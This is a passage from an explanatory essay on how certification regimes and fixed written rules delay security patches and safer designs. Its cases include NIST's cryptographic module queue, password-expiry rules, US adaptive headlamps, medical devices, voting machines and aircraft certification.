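NIST had 181 modules in process on 30 November 2026 and listed 172 of them by name (NIST, 2026). Of the named modules, 69 were under review and 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Another 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer the CMVP's comments, so the reviewers did not cause all of the delay.

The date beside each module is the day it entered its present stage, not the day it joined the list, so a long wait can look short. Janovsky and colleagues' project, sec-certs, keeps copies of the list, and its *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* uses them to reconstruct one module's progress. The module was already waiting for review on 7 June 2025 and stayed at that stage for at least 250 days. The review took about 50 days, and the laboratory then needed 40 days to deal with comments. The module reached the final stage on 14 May 2026, after at least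 341 days on the list. On 12 May, the list would have shown a date of 3 April for it, less than six weeks before.

SK hynix's PE9010 and PE9030 M.2 storage drive had waited even longer. It entered "pending review" on 8 August 2025 and was still there almost sixteen months later. The CMVP may not have caused the delay, because a review cannot begin until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee. Three other SK hynix entries had been pending since late 2025, but the remaining nine pending modules had all reached that stage since 28 October 2026. New submissions may therefore be moving faster than the Intel module did, although one day's list is not enough to confirm this.

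These figures cover only submissions that lead to a new certificate. They include larger security updates, which wait in the same queue as new modules. They do not measure how long an urgent patch takes, because repairs made through the CVE route update an existing certificate.

All the named modules were seeking validation under FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-2 certificates were active only until 21 September 2026, when the CMVP moved them to its historical list. A product with only a FIPS 140-2 certificate lost its active status that day, even if its code had not changed and nobody had found a flaw in it. Agencies may keep using a module on the historical list if they assess and accept the risk. An expiry date stops vendors from relying on an old certificate indefinitely, but it also means they must send products they want to keep selling back to the same laboratories and reviewers who handle patches.

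### What a wait costs in exposure

A simple model shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose that flaws in a product become known at random, at an average rate of *L* a year, that the vendor has a fix ready at once, and that each fix waits *T* years for revalidation. A user who runs only certified versions has a known flaw at any given moment if at least one flaw became known during the previous *T* years. The expected number of flaws in that period is *LT*. If they arrive independently, the chance that there were none is e<sup>−*LT*</sup>. The user therefore runs a version with a known flaw for this share of the time:

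1 − e<sup>−*LT*</sup>

| Wait for revalidation | One flaw a year (*L* = 1) | Four flaws a year (*L* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 8% | 28% |
| Three and a half months | 25% | 69% |
| One year | 63% | 98% |

The inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular product. The wait in the middle row is roughly how long OpenSSL's users waited in 2007 and 2008, and a year is close to how long the Intel module took to get a new certificate.

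The same formula applies to the opposite choice, installing every fix at once. A user who does this never runs a version with a known flaw, but has no valid certificate whenever a fix is waiting for approval. With one flaw a year and a year's wait, that is also 63 per cent of the time. Halving the wait to six months reduces the share by less than half, to 39 per cent.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats all flaws as equally serious, although many are hard to exploit and users can sometimes block an attack by other means. It also ignores that flaws tend to cluster, because researchers look harder at a product once someone finds a problem in it. Clustering would reduce the share of time a product has a known flaw but increase the number of flaws open at once.

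### Lighter reviews and automation

The CMVP has tried to shorten the queue by doing less checking itself. From June 2024 it issued interim validations, which lasted two years instead of the usual five. *FIPS 140 validation*, from the California state health agency HCAI, describes the terms. CMVP staff checked that a submission was complete, raised any questions with the laboratory, and marked the certificate as interim. A vendor could later submit the module for a further review, and if it passed, the CMVP would remove the interim label and extend the certificate by three years.

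NIST acknowledges that this procedure relied more on the laboratory and involved less CMVP oversight. atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024) more bluntly calls the result "reduced assurance". Vendors had to choose the interim option by October 2024, and laboratories had until 1 December to submit the modules. By then the queue was much shorter, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), and the CMVP planned to return to normal reviews in 2025. The Intel module still waited 250 days in 2025 and 2026. The first interim certificates reached their two-year limit in mid-2026, so vendors who wanted to keep them had to return for the fuller review.

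NIST's longer-term answer is automation. It concedes that modules are now too numerous and complex for the staff available at vendors, laboratories and the CMVP. In April 2026, Celi, Calis and colleagues published a draft, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, that describes tools for submitting and checking test reports by computer. They had demonstrated the tools in a laboratory environment.

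Much of this work concerns paperwork. A laboratory report has to address every applicable requirement separately, and reviewers have to read the answers. atsec, which helped lead this part of the project, explains that the team sorted the requirements by the evidence they need: the public security policy, other documents, the source code, or a test of the running module. The new tools drop requirements that do not apply to a given module. They also store each piece of information only once, so the documents cannot contradict each other, and use a machine-readable format so that software can check whether a report is complete.

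Public comment on the draft closed on 1 June 2026, and NIST was still reviewing the comments when it last updated the project's page. Celi and colleagues planned no further updates to the publication. Such automation could reduce *T* considerably without lowering the standard of review, but a patched module would still be unvalidated until the new process finished.

### Letting users patch first

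The US government has gone further for cloud services. FedRAMP, which reviews commercial cloud services for use by federal agencies, adopted a policy on cryptographic modules in January 2025 after consulting NIST. Under the policy, providers can follow a "validated module stream", installing only versions that have been validated, or an "update stream", installing the latest patches whether or not they have been validated (FedRAMP, 2025). If a provider cannot get a module that is both validated and free of known vulnerabilities, FedRAMP generally prefers the one without vulnerabilities.

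One of its reasons is that providers that insist on the validated version of a module may also have to keep old versions of other operating system components, which may have serious flaws of their own. The exposure formula, which counts only flaws in the module itself, would then understate the risk of waiting.

The policy still requires providers to record which modules and versions they use, and those on an update stream must be able to show that they submit each new major version to the CMVP within six months of release. FedRAMP also accepts that the older, validated module is sometimes the safer choice, for example when the provider has already blocked the known flaw another way. A new version may contain weaknesses that validation testing would have found. To limit this risk, FedRAMP strongly prefers modules whose algorithms have passed NIST's separate algorithm tests, which a vendor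 can automate and run for every release. These tests are a limited safeguard, since they missed the Dual EC bug hundreds of times.

FedRAMP's newer rules are looser still for most services. Providers could adopt them from July 2026, and FedRAMP begins to require them for existing certifications in January 2027, with a grace period. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), providers in Classes A and B may use validated modules or their update streams, those in Class C should, and only those in Class D must. Even a Class D provider can therefore install a patch before the CMVP has reviewed it. The main restriction is that FedRAMP does not treat an algorithm added by an update as covered if it was not part of the validated module, so a Class D provider has to wait for validation before it can rely on a new and possibly stronger algorithm.

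This policy removes most of the dilemma for cloud providers by accepting that federal data will sometimes depend on code that no laboratory has tested. It applies only to cloud services. An agency that buys its own firewall or encrypted drive has NIST's general advice to patch, but no equivalent rule on what counts as compliance until the patched version is certified.

The European Union's version of Common Criteria, known as EUCC, lets a maker arrange for patches in advance through a form of pre-approved change plan. Under the regulation the European Commission adopted in January 2024, a maker can submit its procedure for developing and installing patches along with the product, and the laboratory evaluates both. The maker can then use the procedure for patches outside the evaluated part of the product, for minor changes it specified beforehand, and for confirmed vulnerabilities with critical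 effects. In a critical case, it must send the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation but may release it to customers at the same time. Larger changes that do not correct a critical flaw still go through the ordinary review. The maker pays to have the procedure evaluated before knowing whether it will need it, and customers have to trust that a procedure the laboratory approved once will keep producing sound patches.

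## Outdated methods kept in force by written rules

Forcing people to change their passwords every few months is an old security practice that written rules have kept in use despite later evidence against it. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites a 1985 US Defense Department guideline as an early source. At that time, a computer could take months to crack a stolen password, so a user who changed it often enough could replace it before the attacker cracked it. A change would also lock out an undetected intruder, although it would not help if the intruder had already done all the damage.

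NIST recommended regular password changes in the 2000s, according to *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment to the agency by Hickford (2024). Auditors also began checking for them. Card brands and banks require many companies that handle payment cards to comply with PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. An assessor examines the company and reports whether it complies, though some companies fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead. Version 3.2.1 of the standard flatly required companies to change user passwords at least once every 90 days, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*.

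### How much an old password reveals

Zhang and colleagues tested whether forcing people to change their passwords shuts an attacker out. Their university made everyone choose a new password every three months and barred reuse within a year. The researchers obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. A hash is a scrambled version that a computer can calculate from a password but cannot easily reverse, so they had to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. They cracked 31,075 passwords and kept the 7,752 accounts for which they had an old password and a later one to try to guess.

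They then simulated an attacker who knows the old password. Their program made small edits to it, such as changing a digit, doubling a symbol or moving the number from the end to the front. One version used a list of 534 edits and tried up to three in a row. It learned which edits to try first from four-fifths of the accounts, then attacked the remaining fifth.

With unlimited guesses, the program found the later password in 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker has unlimited guesses after stealing, for example, a file encrypted under the new password. Websites usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, so the researchers also tried only the 50 most successful edits, one at a time. The most successful edit changed a 1 to a 2. The 50 edits together worked for 17 per cent of accounts and took fewer than five guesses on average.

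People who had edited an old password before tended to do so again, and among them the unlimited attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Stronger passwords did not consistently give more protection. The attack worked on 54 per cent of accounts in the fifth with the weakest passwords, 22 per cent in the next fifth, and 40 per cent in the fifth with the strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to repeat the effort three months later.

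The 41 per cent figure covers only accounts for which the researchers had cracked an earlier password, which excludes about a quarter of the original sample. Even if the attack had failed on every excluded account, it would have worked on about 31 per cent of the total. A real attacker could also use a longer list of edits.

The same figures show that forced changes gave some protection, since they defeated this attack in most accounts. Whether they do more harm than good depends on their side effects. Earlier studies reported that people write passwords down or choose very simple ones when they must change them often, but Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no comparable accounts without forced changes. They concluded that organisations might drop forced changes, perhaps in exchange for asking users to choose a much longer password.

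### NIST's reversal

NIST changed its password advice in 2017, when Revision 3 of its guidelines said that organisations should not require regular changes without a sign that someone had stolen the password. Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-63B Rev4* credits that revision with breaking the tradition of 90-day changes. NIST explained that attackers who have a leaked password can try the same common edits that users make when they change it, so the change gives a false sense of security. It added that people are more likely to choose a weak password if they know they will soon have to replace it.

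In NIST's guidelines, "should not" discourages a practice but allows it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "should not" to "shall not" for routine password changes, so an organisation that requires them does not conform. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that a password has leaked. The revision also raises the minimum length from 8 to 15 characters where a password is the only protection, and requires organisations to check every new password against a list of common and stolen ones.

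The reversal therefore became advice seven years after the 2010 study and a requirement fifteen years after it. Many practitioners may have missed it. In 2024, Hickford asked NIST for plainer wording because many of the security professionals Hickford had worked with still believed that the agency recommended regular changes. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how an old rule can survive in company policies after the agency that issued it has dropped it.

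### What PCI DSS still requires

The current version of the card standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has a much narrower rule, which applies only where users log in with a password alone. Even then, a company can either require new passwords every 90 days or run software that decides in real time whether to admit a user, based on factors such as device, location and time of day.

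The rule does not apply where users need a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as the PCI Security Standards Council confirms in its FAQ. Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to require this multi-factor authentication for nearly all access to the part of their network that handles card data. According to the Council's *Why do requirements 8.3.9 and 8.3.10.1 focus on passwords/passphrases*, password-only logins can remain on connected systems that the user cannot use to reach the card data, and on systems inside the protected network once the user has passed multi-factor authentication at its edge.

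On the same date the council also began requiring service providers, which handle card data for other companies, to enforce the 90-day rule for business customers with password-only logins or use the real-time software. Previously, providers only had to advise these customers to change their passwords periodically. Four months after the requirement began, NIST prohibited regular changes, but the council's guidance still defends them on the old ground that they give an attacker less time to crack a password or use a stolen one.

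A company can follow both standards on this point by using multi-factor authentication everywhere, but no login system can follow both sets of rules on password contents as written. PCI DSS requires both letters and numbers, while NIST forbids any rule about mixing character types.

Whether the 90-day rule amounts to lock-in depends on what the alternatives cost. Dropping forced password changes takes almost no engineering work, so without PCI DSS, a company that would benefit from dropping them would do so. Under PCI DSS, it must first install multi-factor authentication or the real-time software on the affected systems. If that costs more than the company would gain from dropping the changes, the old practice persists. The extra cost is probably modest for a company that already runs multi-factor authentication for its card data, and the purchase also improves security. gerardopapyri.pages.dev's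 *On PCI DSS v4 and Passwords* suggests that most companies probably keep the 90-day reset because it is the easiest way to comply, but acknowledges that it has no data on this.

The PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on the whole standard from 3 June to 20 July 2026 (*Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions*, 2026), so the rule may change again.

### Nine years to approve a better headlamp

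Written rules can also keep a newer method off the market. The US car lighting standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, requires a lower beam, which limits glare for other drivers, and an upper beam, which lights the road farther ahead. Most drivers rarely use the upper beam, even where the lower beam lights too little of the road. An adaptive headlamp uses a camera to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. The rest of the beam can stay as bright as an upper beam, so the driver can see a distant pedestrian even when another car is approaching.

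The US federal standard for headlamps set minimum and maximum brightness for each beam and did not allow both beams to be on together, except momentarily. BMW and Volkswagen told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standard, that their adaptive lamps might not comply. US car makers certify their own vehicles, so no evaluator could settle the question before sale. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (NHTSA, 2022) attributes the absence of adaptive lamps from the US market largely to this uncertainty, which NHTSA had never formally resolved.

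The main dates were:

- 2006: European regulators allow adaptive headlamps.
- 29 March 2013: Toyota petitions NHTSA to change the US standard.
- 2016 and October 2017: Volkswagen, then BMW, asks for a temporary exemption.
- 12 October 2018: NHTSA publishes a proposed rule.
- November 2021: a new infrastructure law gives NHTSA two years to allow the lamps.
- 22 February 2022: NHTSA allows them, with immediate effect.

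Toyota had waited almost nine years for approval. Drivers in Japan, Canada and Europe had been able to buy the lamps for more than a decade, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Advanced Headlights Approved By NHTSA* (2022). Some petitioners then asked NHTSA to reconsider the details, and it turned them all down in December 2024 in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2024).

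No one knows how many people the delay harmed. NHTSA expected adaptive lamps to reduce the risk of crashes, but concluded that it could not quantify the benefit because it could not accurately estimate how many crashes the lamps might affect or how well they would work. It cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that 29 per cent of US road deaths in 2014 occurred in the dark on unlit roads. Headlamps matter on such roads, but adaptive lamps could prevent far fewer deaths than that, since alcohol and tiredness contributed to many of those crashes and some of the cars would have had no other traffic nearby.

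The agency also had reason to be careful, because an adaptive lamp that fails to detect an oncoming car shines something like an upper beam into the other driver's eyes. When NHTSA asked for comments on headlamp glare in 2001, it received more than 5,000, most of them about glare at night, and Congress ordered a study of the problem in 2005. Some of the nine years went into research and track tests that a careful regulator would have wanted anyway.

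### Why written rules fall behind

US law made the decision on adaptive headlamps slower than it was in Europe. In Europe, an independent engineer drives a new model on public roads and judges whether its lamps dazzle anyone. This is close to an outcome-based rule, and regulators could apply it to adaptive lamps without first working out how to measure glare from a moving beam. US safety standards must use objective terms, because makers certify their own cars and need to know in advance whether they will pass. NHTSA therefore rejected the European road test and had to develop one based on measurements.

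In June 2016, the engineering society SAE published its own measurable test, a recommended practice called J3069, based partly on NHTSA's research. A car drives along a straight track past lamps that imitate other vehicles, while light meters beside the lamps record the glare. At 60 metres, for example, an oncoming driver may receive no more than 0.7 lux, and at 120 metres no more than 0.3. If a lamp on the track suddenly lights up, the headlamps have two and a half seconds to adapt. NHTSA's 2018 proposal instead used real vehicles on the track, in situations drawn partly from the European road test. After companies in the industry objected to the cost of a separate US test, the agency moved closer to J3069 and replaced the vehicles with fixtures. But it kept curved routes to see how the lamps would behave on real bends, and it fitted the fixtures with lamps from production vehicles.

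Delay also arises because laws often cite a particular edition of a technical standard. When Congress ordered NHTSA to allow adaptive headlamps, it defined them as lamps that meet J3069 as published on 30 June 2016, although SAE had issued a revised edition in March 2021, eight months before the law took effect. Legislators have good reasons to name an edition, because companies can then see exactly what the law requires and a private society cannot change the law by revising its own document. But the law then keeps citing the old edition, even after engineers revise the standard, until somebody with authority updates the law.

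The dated reference did little harm in this case because Congress also let NHTSA adopt a later edition. NHTSA departed from both editions because it concluded that J3069 alone would not make the lamps safe enough. If the law had lacked such a clause, the agency would have had to either use an outdated test or go back to Congress.

Assessors also help keep outdated methods in place because some rules are much easier to check than others. A PCI DSS assessor can check a 90-day limit by looking at one setting. An assessor who accepts a company's own method has to understand it, design a test for it and defend the result. Many assessors would presumably prefer to check the setting, and so would a company that pays for the assessor's time.

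Officials may have a further reason to refuse exceptions. If an official grants one and someone dies, the record names the official who approved it. If the official refuses, nobody can identify the people the better product would have saved, and nobody complains on their behalf. The same imbalance could have influenced NIST when it refused an exception for Crypto++. It is also consistent with the headlamp delay, but that delay has other explanations, including the glare complaints and the need for an objective test.

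### Ways around a rule

Both regimes let applicants depart from a rule, but only under strict conditions. Under PCI DSS, a company can propose a compensating control, a different safeguard that makes up for the missing one. It must document a real technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement. The substitute must give a similar level of protection, address any added risk, and go beyond what PCI DSS already requires for the same system. For example, if a supplier has not yet released a security patch, a company might isolate the vulnerable machine, let only a few devices connect to it, and monitor all its traffic. The assessor reviews the arrangement every year.

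This route is no use to a company that thinks the rule is wrong. Almost any company can make its staff change their passwords every 90 days, so it has no constraint to document, even if it has strong evidence that the changes do not help.

The customised approach is for companies that could meet a requirement but prefer another way. For most requirements, PCI DSS now states an objective alongside the prescribed method, and a company may meet the objective instead. It must:

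1. describe its own control in detail and analyse the risks;
2. test the control and record the results;
3. keep monitoring whether it works;
4. give all this evidence to an assessor, who designs a separate set of tests.

Under the customized approach, an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it. Companies that use the self-assessment questionnaire cannot take this approach unless they arrange a full assessment, and card brands and banks may restrict it further. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the approach suits organisations with robust risk management, and the council published new guidance in June 2026 because people often misunderstood both this approach and compensating controls.

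Under the customised approach, a company must still meet the password rule's stated objective, which is that nobody can go on using a stolen password indefinitely if the theft goes undetected. A company that simply adopted NIST's policy would fail this objective, because the policy is to force a change only when there is evidence of theft, so an undetected thief could keep using the password for years. The council seems to have derived the objective from the old method, so a company has to accept the reasoning behind regular changes before it can propose anything else. The risk the council describes is real, but NIST accepts it in return for passwords that it expects to be harder to guess.

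The customised approach works better for the requirement to mix letters and numbers. The objective of that requirement is to stop attackers from finding a password by brute-force guessing, and a company could try to show that long passwords, checked against a list of stolen ones, achieve this.

Car makers had a harder time. NHTSA can temporarily exempt a new safety feature if that would make it easier to develop the feature or test it on the road. The maker has to show that the feature is at least as safe as the standard requires, and NHTSA denies applications that lack adequate justification (Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing of applications*). An exemption also covers no more than 2,500 vehicles per company in 12 months (Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on adaptive driving beam petitions*). BMW and Volkswagen wanted exemptions for adaptive driving beam headlamps partly to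 collect data on how the lamps performed in use, but they needed evidence of safety to get the exemptions. They could draw on experience from Europe, but the maker of an entirely new device would have less evidence to offer.

NHTSA asked BMW and Volkswagen for more information in 2018, then made no decision until the day it changed the standard, when it denied their petitions as unnecessary (*BMW of North America, LLC and Volkswagen Group of America*, Federal Register, 2022). Volkswagen had waited more than five years and BMW more than four, even though consumer advocates had given at least conditional support. For a car maker, an undecided petition has the same effect as a refusal, because the lamps stay illegal or of doubtful legality. A PCI DSS assessor, by contrast, must reach a finding on a customised control before completing the report, so the company gets an answer.

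### The case for fixed methods

The delays make fixed methods look worse than they are. A rule that names a method is easy to check, and a small firm can follow it without employing anyone who understands the underlying risk. For this reason, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends its prescribed methods to companies new to information security. A shop with one card terminal would gain little from being allowed to write its own risk analysis.

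A fixed method is also hard to dispute. PCI DSS lets companies decide how often to do some tasks, provided that a risk analysis supports the interval. A company that wants to save money can usually find an analyst to support a longer interval, but if the rule sets a limit of 90 days, the company cannot justify 120. Likewise, a maker can dispute an engineer's opinion that its headlamps are dazzling more easily than it can dispute a light meter reading. AI rules that list specific tests are hard to dispute for the same reason.

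A body that regularly revises its rules can also raise standards quickly by requiring specific methods. PCI DSS kept the outdated 90-day rule, but it also raised the minimum password length from seven characters to twelve and made multi-factor authentication compulsory for most access to card data. Both changes took full effect in March 2025, and an assessor can check them by inspecting settings. Many companies would probably have delayed these changes if the standard had required only that they protect accounts adequately.

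NIST itself replaced one fixed method with another. Its 2017 guidance discouraged regular password changes but left room for an organisation with an unusual reason to require them. NIST later chose a flat prohibition and a minimum password length of 15 characters. These rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they will also need revising if attackers or users change their habits.

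## Approval costs that favour older designs

A safety rule can keep old designs on sale even if it lets makers choose their own methods. A maker has to pay for approval again to sell a new design, however much safer it is, but not to keep selling the old one.

### When a safer design is not worth submitting

Medical devices offer an example of these costs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey in which companies put the average cost of this route at $24 million and the delay at ten months. For Class III devices, which need clinical evidence, the average cost was $75 million.

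Suppose a firm sells a cleared infusion pump, and its engineers design a version that would prevent $60 million worth of patient injuries. The firm would capture $30 million of that benefit through higher prices and fewer lawsuits. The engineering would cost $10 million. The firm could also make a small improvement to the existing pump that needs no new clearance.

| Option ($ million) | Gain to the firm | Engineering | Approval | Net |
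|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old pump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small improvement | 6 | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| Safer design, if approval were free | 30 | 10 | 0 | +20 |
| Safer design, with 510(k) costs | 30 | 10 | 24 | −4 |

The firm makes the small improvement and drops the safer design, even though the safer design would have been worth $26 million to society after the cost of the review (60 − 10 − 24). If the pump would have sold for five years, losing ten months of sales to the delay cuts the firm's gain from $30 million to $25 million and increases its loss to $9 million.

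Whether a safer pump is worth developing depends largely on how many the firm expects to sell, because approval costs the same for a thousand pumps as for a million. If the firm gains $300 on each safer pump, it needs to sell about 33,000 to recover the engineering cost, but about 113,000 to recover the approval cost as well. Firms are therefore most likely to abandon safer designs in small markets, such as those for voting machines and light aircraft.

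The example probably overstates the cost for an established firm, because most of the companies in the survey were at an early stage and reported all their FDA-related costs. A firm can also submit several improvements together, as OpenSSL did with its validations. Two redesigns that were each worth $20 million before approval costs would together net $16 million after a single $24 million review. The old design then stays on sale only until the firm has enough improvements to justify a submission.

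A design without a precedent may take longer to approve. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34 per cent longer in approval than the second. Stern put the cost of this delay at 7 per cent of the product's expected lifetime revenue, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

### New voting machines with old software

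In July 2019, the Associated Press's *New election systems use outdated software* reported that most of the 10,000 or so election jurisdictions in the United States, by a wide margin, still relied on Windows 7 or something older for jobs such as designing ballots, setting up voting machines and counting the votes. Its reporter had read hundreds of pages of technical documents and contacted every state. Microsoft was to end support for Windows 7 on 14 January 2020, although MeriTalk noted that it would sell security updates until 2023.

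Some of these systems were new. In April 2018 Pennsylvania had told its counties to replace their equipment to defend against hacking, and nearly 60 per cent had acted, helped by $14.15 million in mostly federal money. Although Windows 10 had by then been on sale for four years, many of the systems they bought still ran the old software, according to TribLive's *New election systems use vulnerable software*.

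The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) accredits the laboratories that test voting systems and certifies the systems that pass. A maker that moves a certified system to a new version of Windows needs the EAC's approval. The Associated Press could not tell whether makers would get updated systems certified in time for the 2020 elections, but the South Carolina State Election Commission said in its *SEC Statement on New Voting System Software Updates* (2019) that it fully expected to use a Windows 10 version for every election in 2020.

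The Associated Press showed how common the old software was, but not how much certification contributed to its use. Counties rarely replace voting machines and have little money for them, and a maker might have delayed the move to Windows 10 even without certification. Nobody has compared these systems with uncertified versions from the same makers.

The EAC divides changes to a certified system into two classes. A "de minimis" change is so minor that it needs no new testing, but the laboratory must endorse it and the EAC must approve it. Any other change is a "modification", and EAC's *Engineering Change Orders* (2025) requires the maker to submit it for testing and review. An earlier edition of the rules defined a de minimis change as a change to hardware, so software changes had no quick route. In November 2019, four months after the Associated Press story, EAC's *Software De Minimis Changes*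 (2019) set one out. The maker describes the change and explains why it is needed, the laboratory states in writing why it will not alter the system's reliability, functionality or operation, and the EAC makes the final decision.

EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) now allows security patches to take this route. This makes small repairs cheaper, but a maker still needs two approvals for each patch. Moving to a new operating system would probably count as a modification, so the rule also makes continuing to patch the old one relatively more attractive.

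The transition to the EAC's newer standard has been slow. The EAC adopted version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) on 10 February 2021 but did not certify the first system to it, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, until 7 July 2025. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) lists 88 systems as of 7 January 2026, of which two met version 2.0, 81 met the 2005 standard and five met a 2002 standard. The EAC certified an updated version of ClearVote to the 2005 standard as recently as 19 November 2025.

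EAC (2026) named five more systems under test against version 2.0, each from a different maker. Eight Virginia localities have chosen Verity Vanguard, and six were due to use it for the first time in November 2026, according to Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard*. The EAC wants to update the standard in smaller steps, which could make each move to a new version cheaper. As of October 2026 it was still reviewing version 2.1, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

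Old certificates have no general expiry date that would force makers to adopt the new standard. Under *NOC 26-01* (2026), the EAC removes a system from its active list once the maker has stopped supporting it and no jurisdiction uses it. A system can therefore stay on the list if even one county still uses it. An earlier cut-off would push makers towards the new standard, but it could leave counties with uncertified equipment they cannot afford to replace.

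### Small aircraft and their instruments

When Congress ordered a rewrite of the rules for small aircraft in 2013, it found that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old and blamed regulatory barriers for the lack of new designs. Buyers could still order a new Cessna 172, a model first approved in 1955.

Certification costs also kept old instruments in use. Owners of factory-built aircraft generally need Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approval both for an instrument and for installing it in their model. Most of these requirements don't apply to people who build their own aircraft, and many of them were using inexpensive electronic attitude displays, which show whether the aircraft is level, by the mid-2000s. The FAA approved one of these displays, the Dynon D10A, for common Cessna and Piper models about ten years later, in 2016. Many owners of those models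 had meanwhile kept mechanical gyroscopes, which wear out and can fail without an obvious warning.

This is fairly good evidence that certification kept the older instruments in use, because the same company's display was available to one group of owners but not the other. It does not show that pilots would be safer without certification. Home-built aircraft have more accidents than factory-built ones, for many reasons besides their instruments.

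The FAA made some safety equipment easier to approve before it finished the wider rewrite. In February 2014 it simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators, which warn a pilot that the wing is close to stalling. A maker could build the indicator to an industry standard and send the FAA a letter certifying that it had done so. In 2016 the agency extended a similar approach to other safety equipment that no rule requires. The main condition is that a failure must not create a serious hazard, so a supplementary warning device can qualify more easily than an instrument the pilot has to rely on.

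The rewritten rules took effect on 30 August 2017. They cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and mostly replace detailed design requirements with outcome-based rules. For example, the old rules required most single-engine aircraft to show that they could recover from a spin. The new ones require that the aircraft not tend to leave controlled flight by accident, which makers can achieve in various ways. Makers can use industry standards that the FAA has accepted, and engineers can revise those standards without waiting for a new federal rule. A new design must still be certified, though, and the rewrite did not by itself modernise the aircraft already flying.

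### What investigators said about the 737 MAX

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967. When a maker changes an approved aircraft, the changed areas generally have to meet current rules, while the rest can stay under older ones. The maker can also ask for an exception where compliance would be impractical. Boeing used such an exception to keep the 737's older system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing also had reason to stay close to the old design because airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training.

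The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. False readings triggered it repeatedly in October 2018 and March 2019, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Indonesian investigators blamed the first crash on a combination of causes, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and the airline's maintenance. A US House committee also blamed commercial pressure, Boeing's concealment of information and weak FAA oversight. It found that Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training had influenced its decisions about MCAS.

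A joint review by aviation authorities from several countries criticised the process for approving changed aircraft. Certification reviewers had looked at the changes piece by piece, and the panel recommended that they assess the effects on the whole aircraft and its crew. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the Boeing 737 MAX would not have been safer if the FAA had certified it as a new type.

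Investigators did not agree that the amended certificate caused the crashes. The approval rules and the cost of retraining gave Boeing reasons to keep updating an old design, but neither required MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Boeing had put a version of MCAS that compared two sensors on a military tanker, which was also derived from an older airliner. The older crew-alerting system is a clearer example of approval rules preserving an old design, though it is hard to say how much a newer one would have helped the pilots.

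### Security patches the FAA's medical counterpart did not have to approve

In spring 2009, security researchers found the Conficker worm, a self-spreading program that attacked Windows, on more than 300 computers that hospitals used to display medical scans, all from one manufacturer. Rodney Joffe, who helped lead the response to the worm, told a congressional committee on 1 May that regulations had prevented hospital staff from repairing the machines. CBS News' *Feds' Red Tape Left Medical Devices Infected With Computer Virus* reported as fact that the hospitals had to wait 90 days.

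The 90-day rule appears not to have existed. Joffe had heard of it in a telephone call with the manufacturer, according to AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm highlights PACS cybersecurity issues*, which also quotes Nick Mankovich, a security director at Philips, calling it "misinformation". The FDA's *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software*, published in January 2005, four years before the outbreak, answered "Usually not" to the question of whether a security patch needed FDA review.

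The exceptions were narrow. A manufacturer needed a new 510(k) clearance if a patch could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which the FDA considered possible but unlikely. A patch to a Class III device needed approval if it changed the device's approved uses or if the manufacturer judged that it would make the device less safe or effective. Manufacturers could report other Class III patches in their annual reports. The FDA required manufacturers to validate every patch by checking that the device still worked properly, but it expected ordinary analysis and testing to be enough, without a clinical trial.

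Six months after the hearing, FDA (2009) acknowledged "misinterpretation" of its rules and issued a reminder that security patches typically did not need its approval. The confusion continued, and Talbot (2012), in *Computer Viruses Are "Rampant" on Medical Devices in Hospitals*, described 664 devices at one Boston hospital that ran old versions of Windows. The manufacturers would not modify the devices or let the hospital modify them, even to add antivirus software, because of disagreements over whether changes could conflict with FDA reviews.

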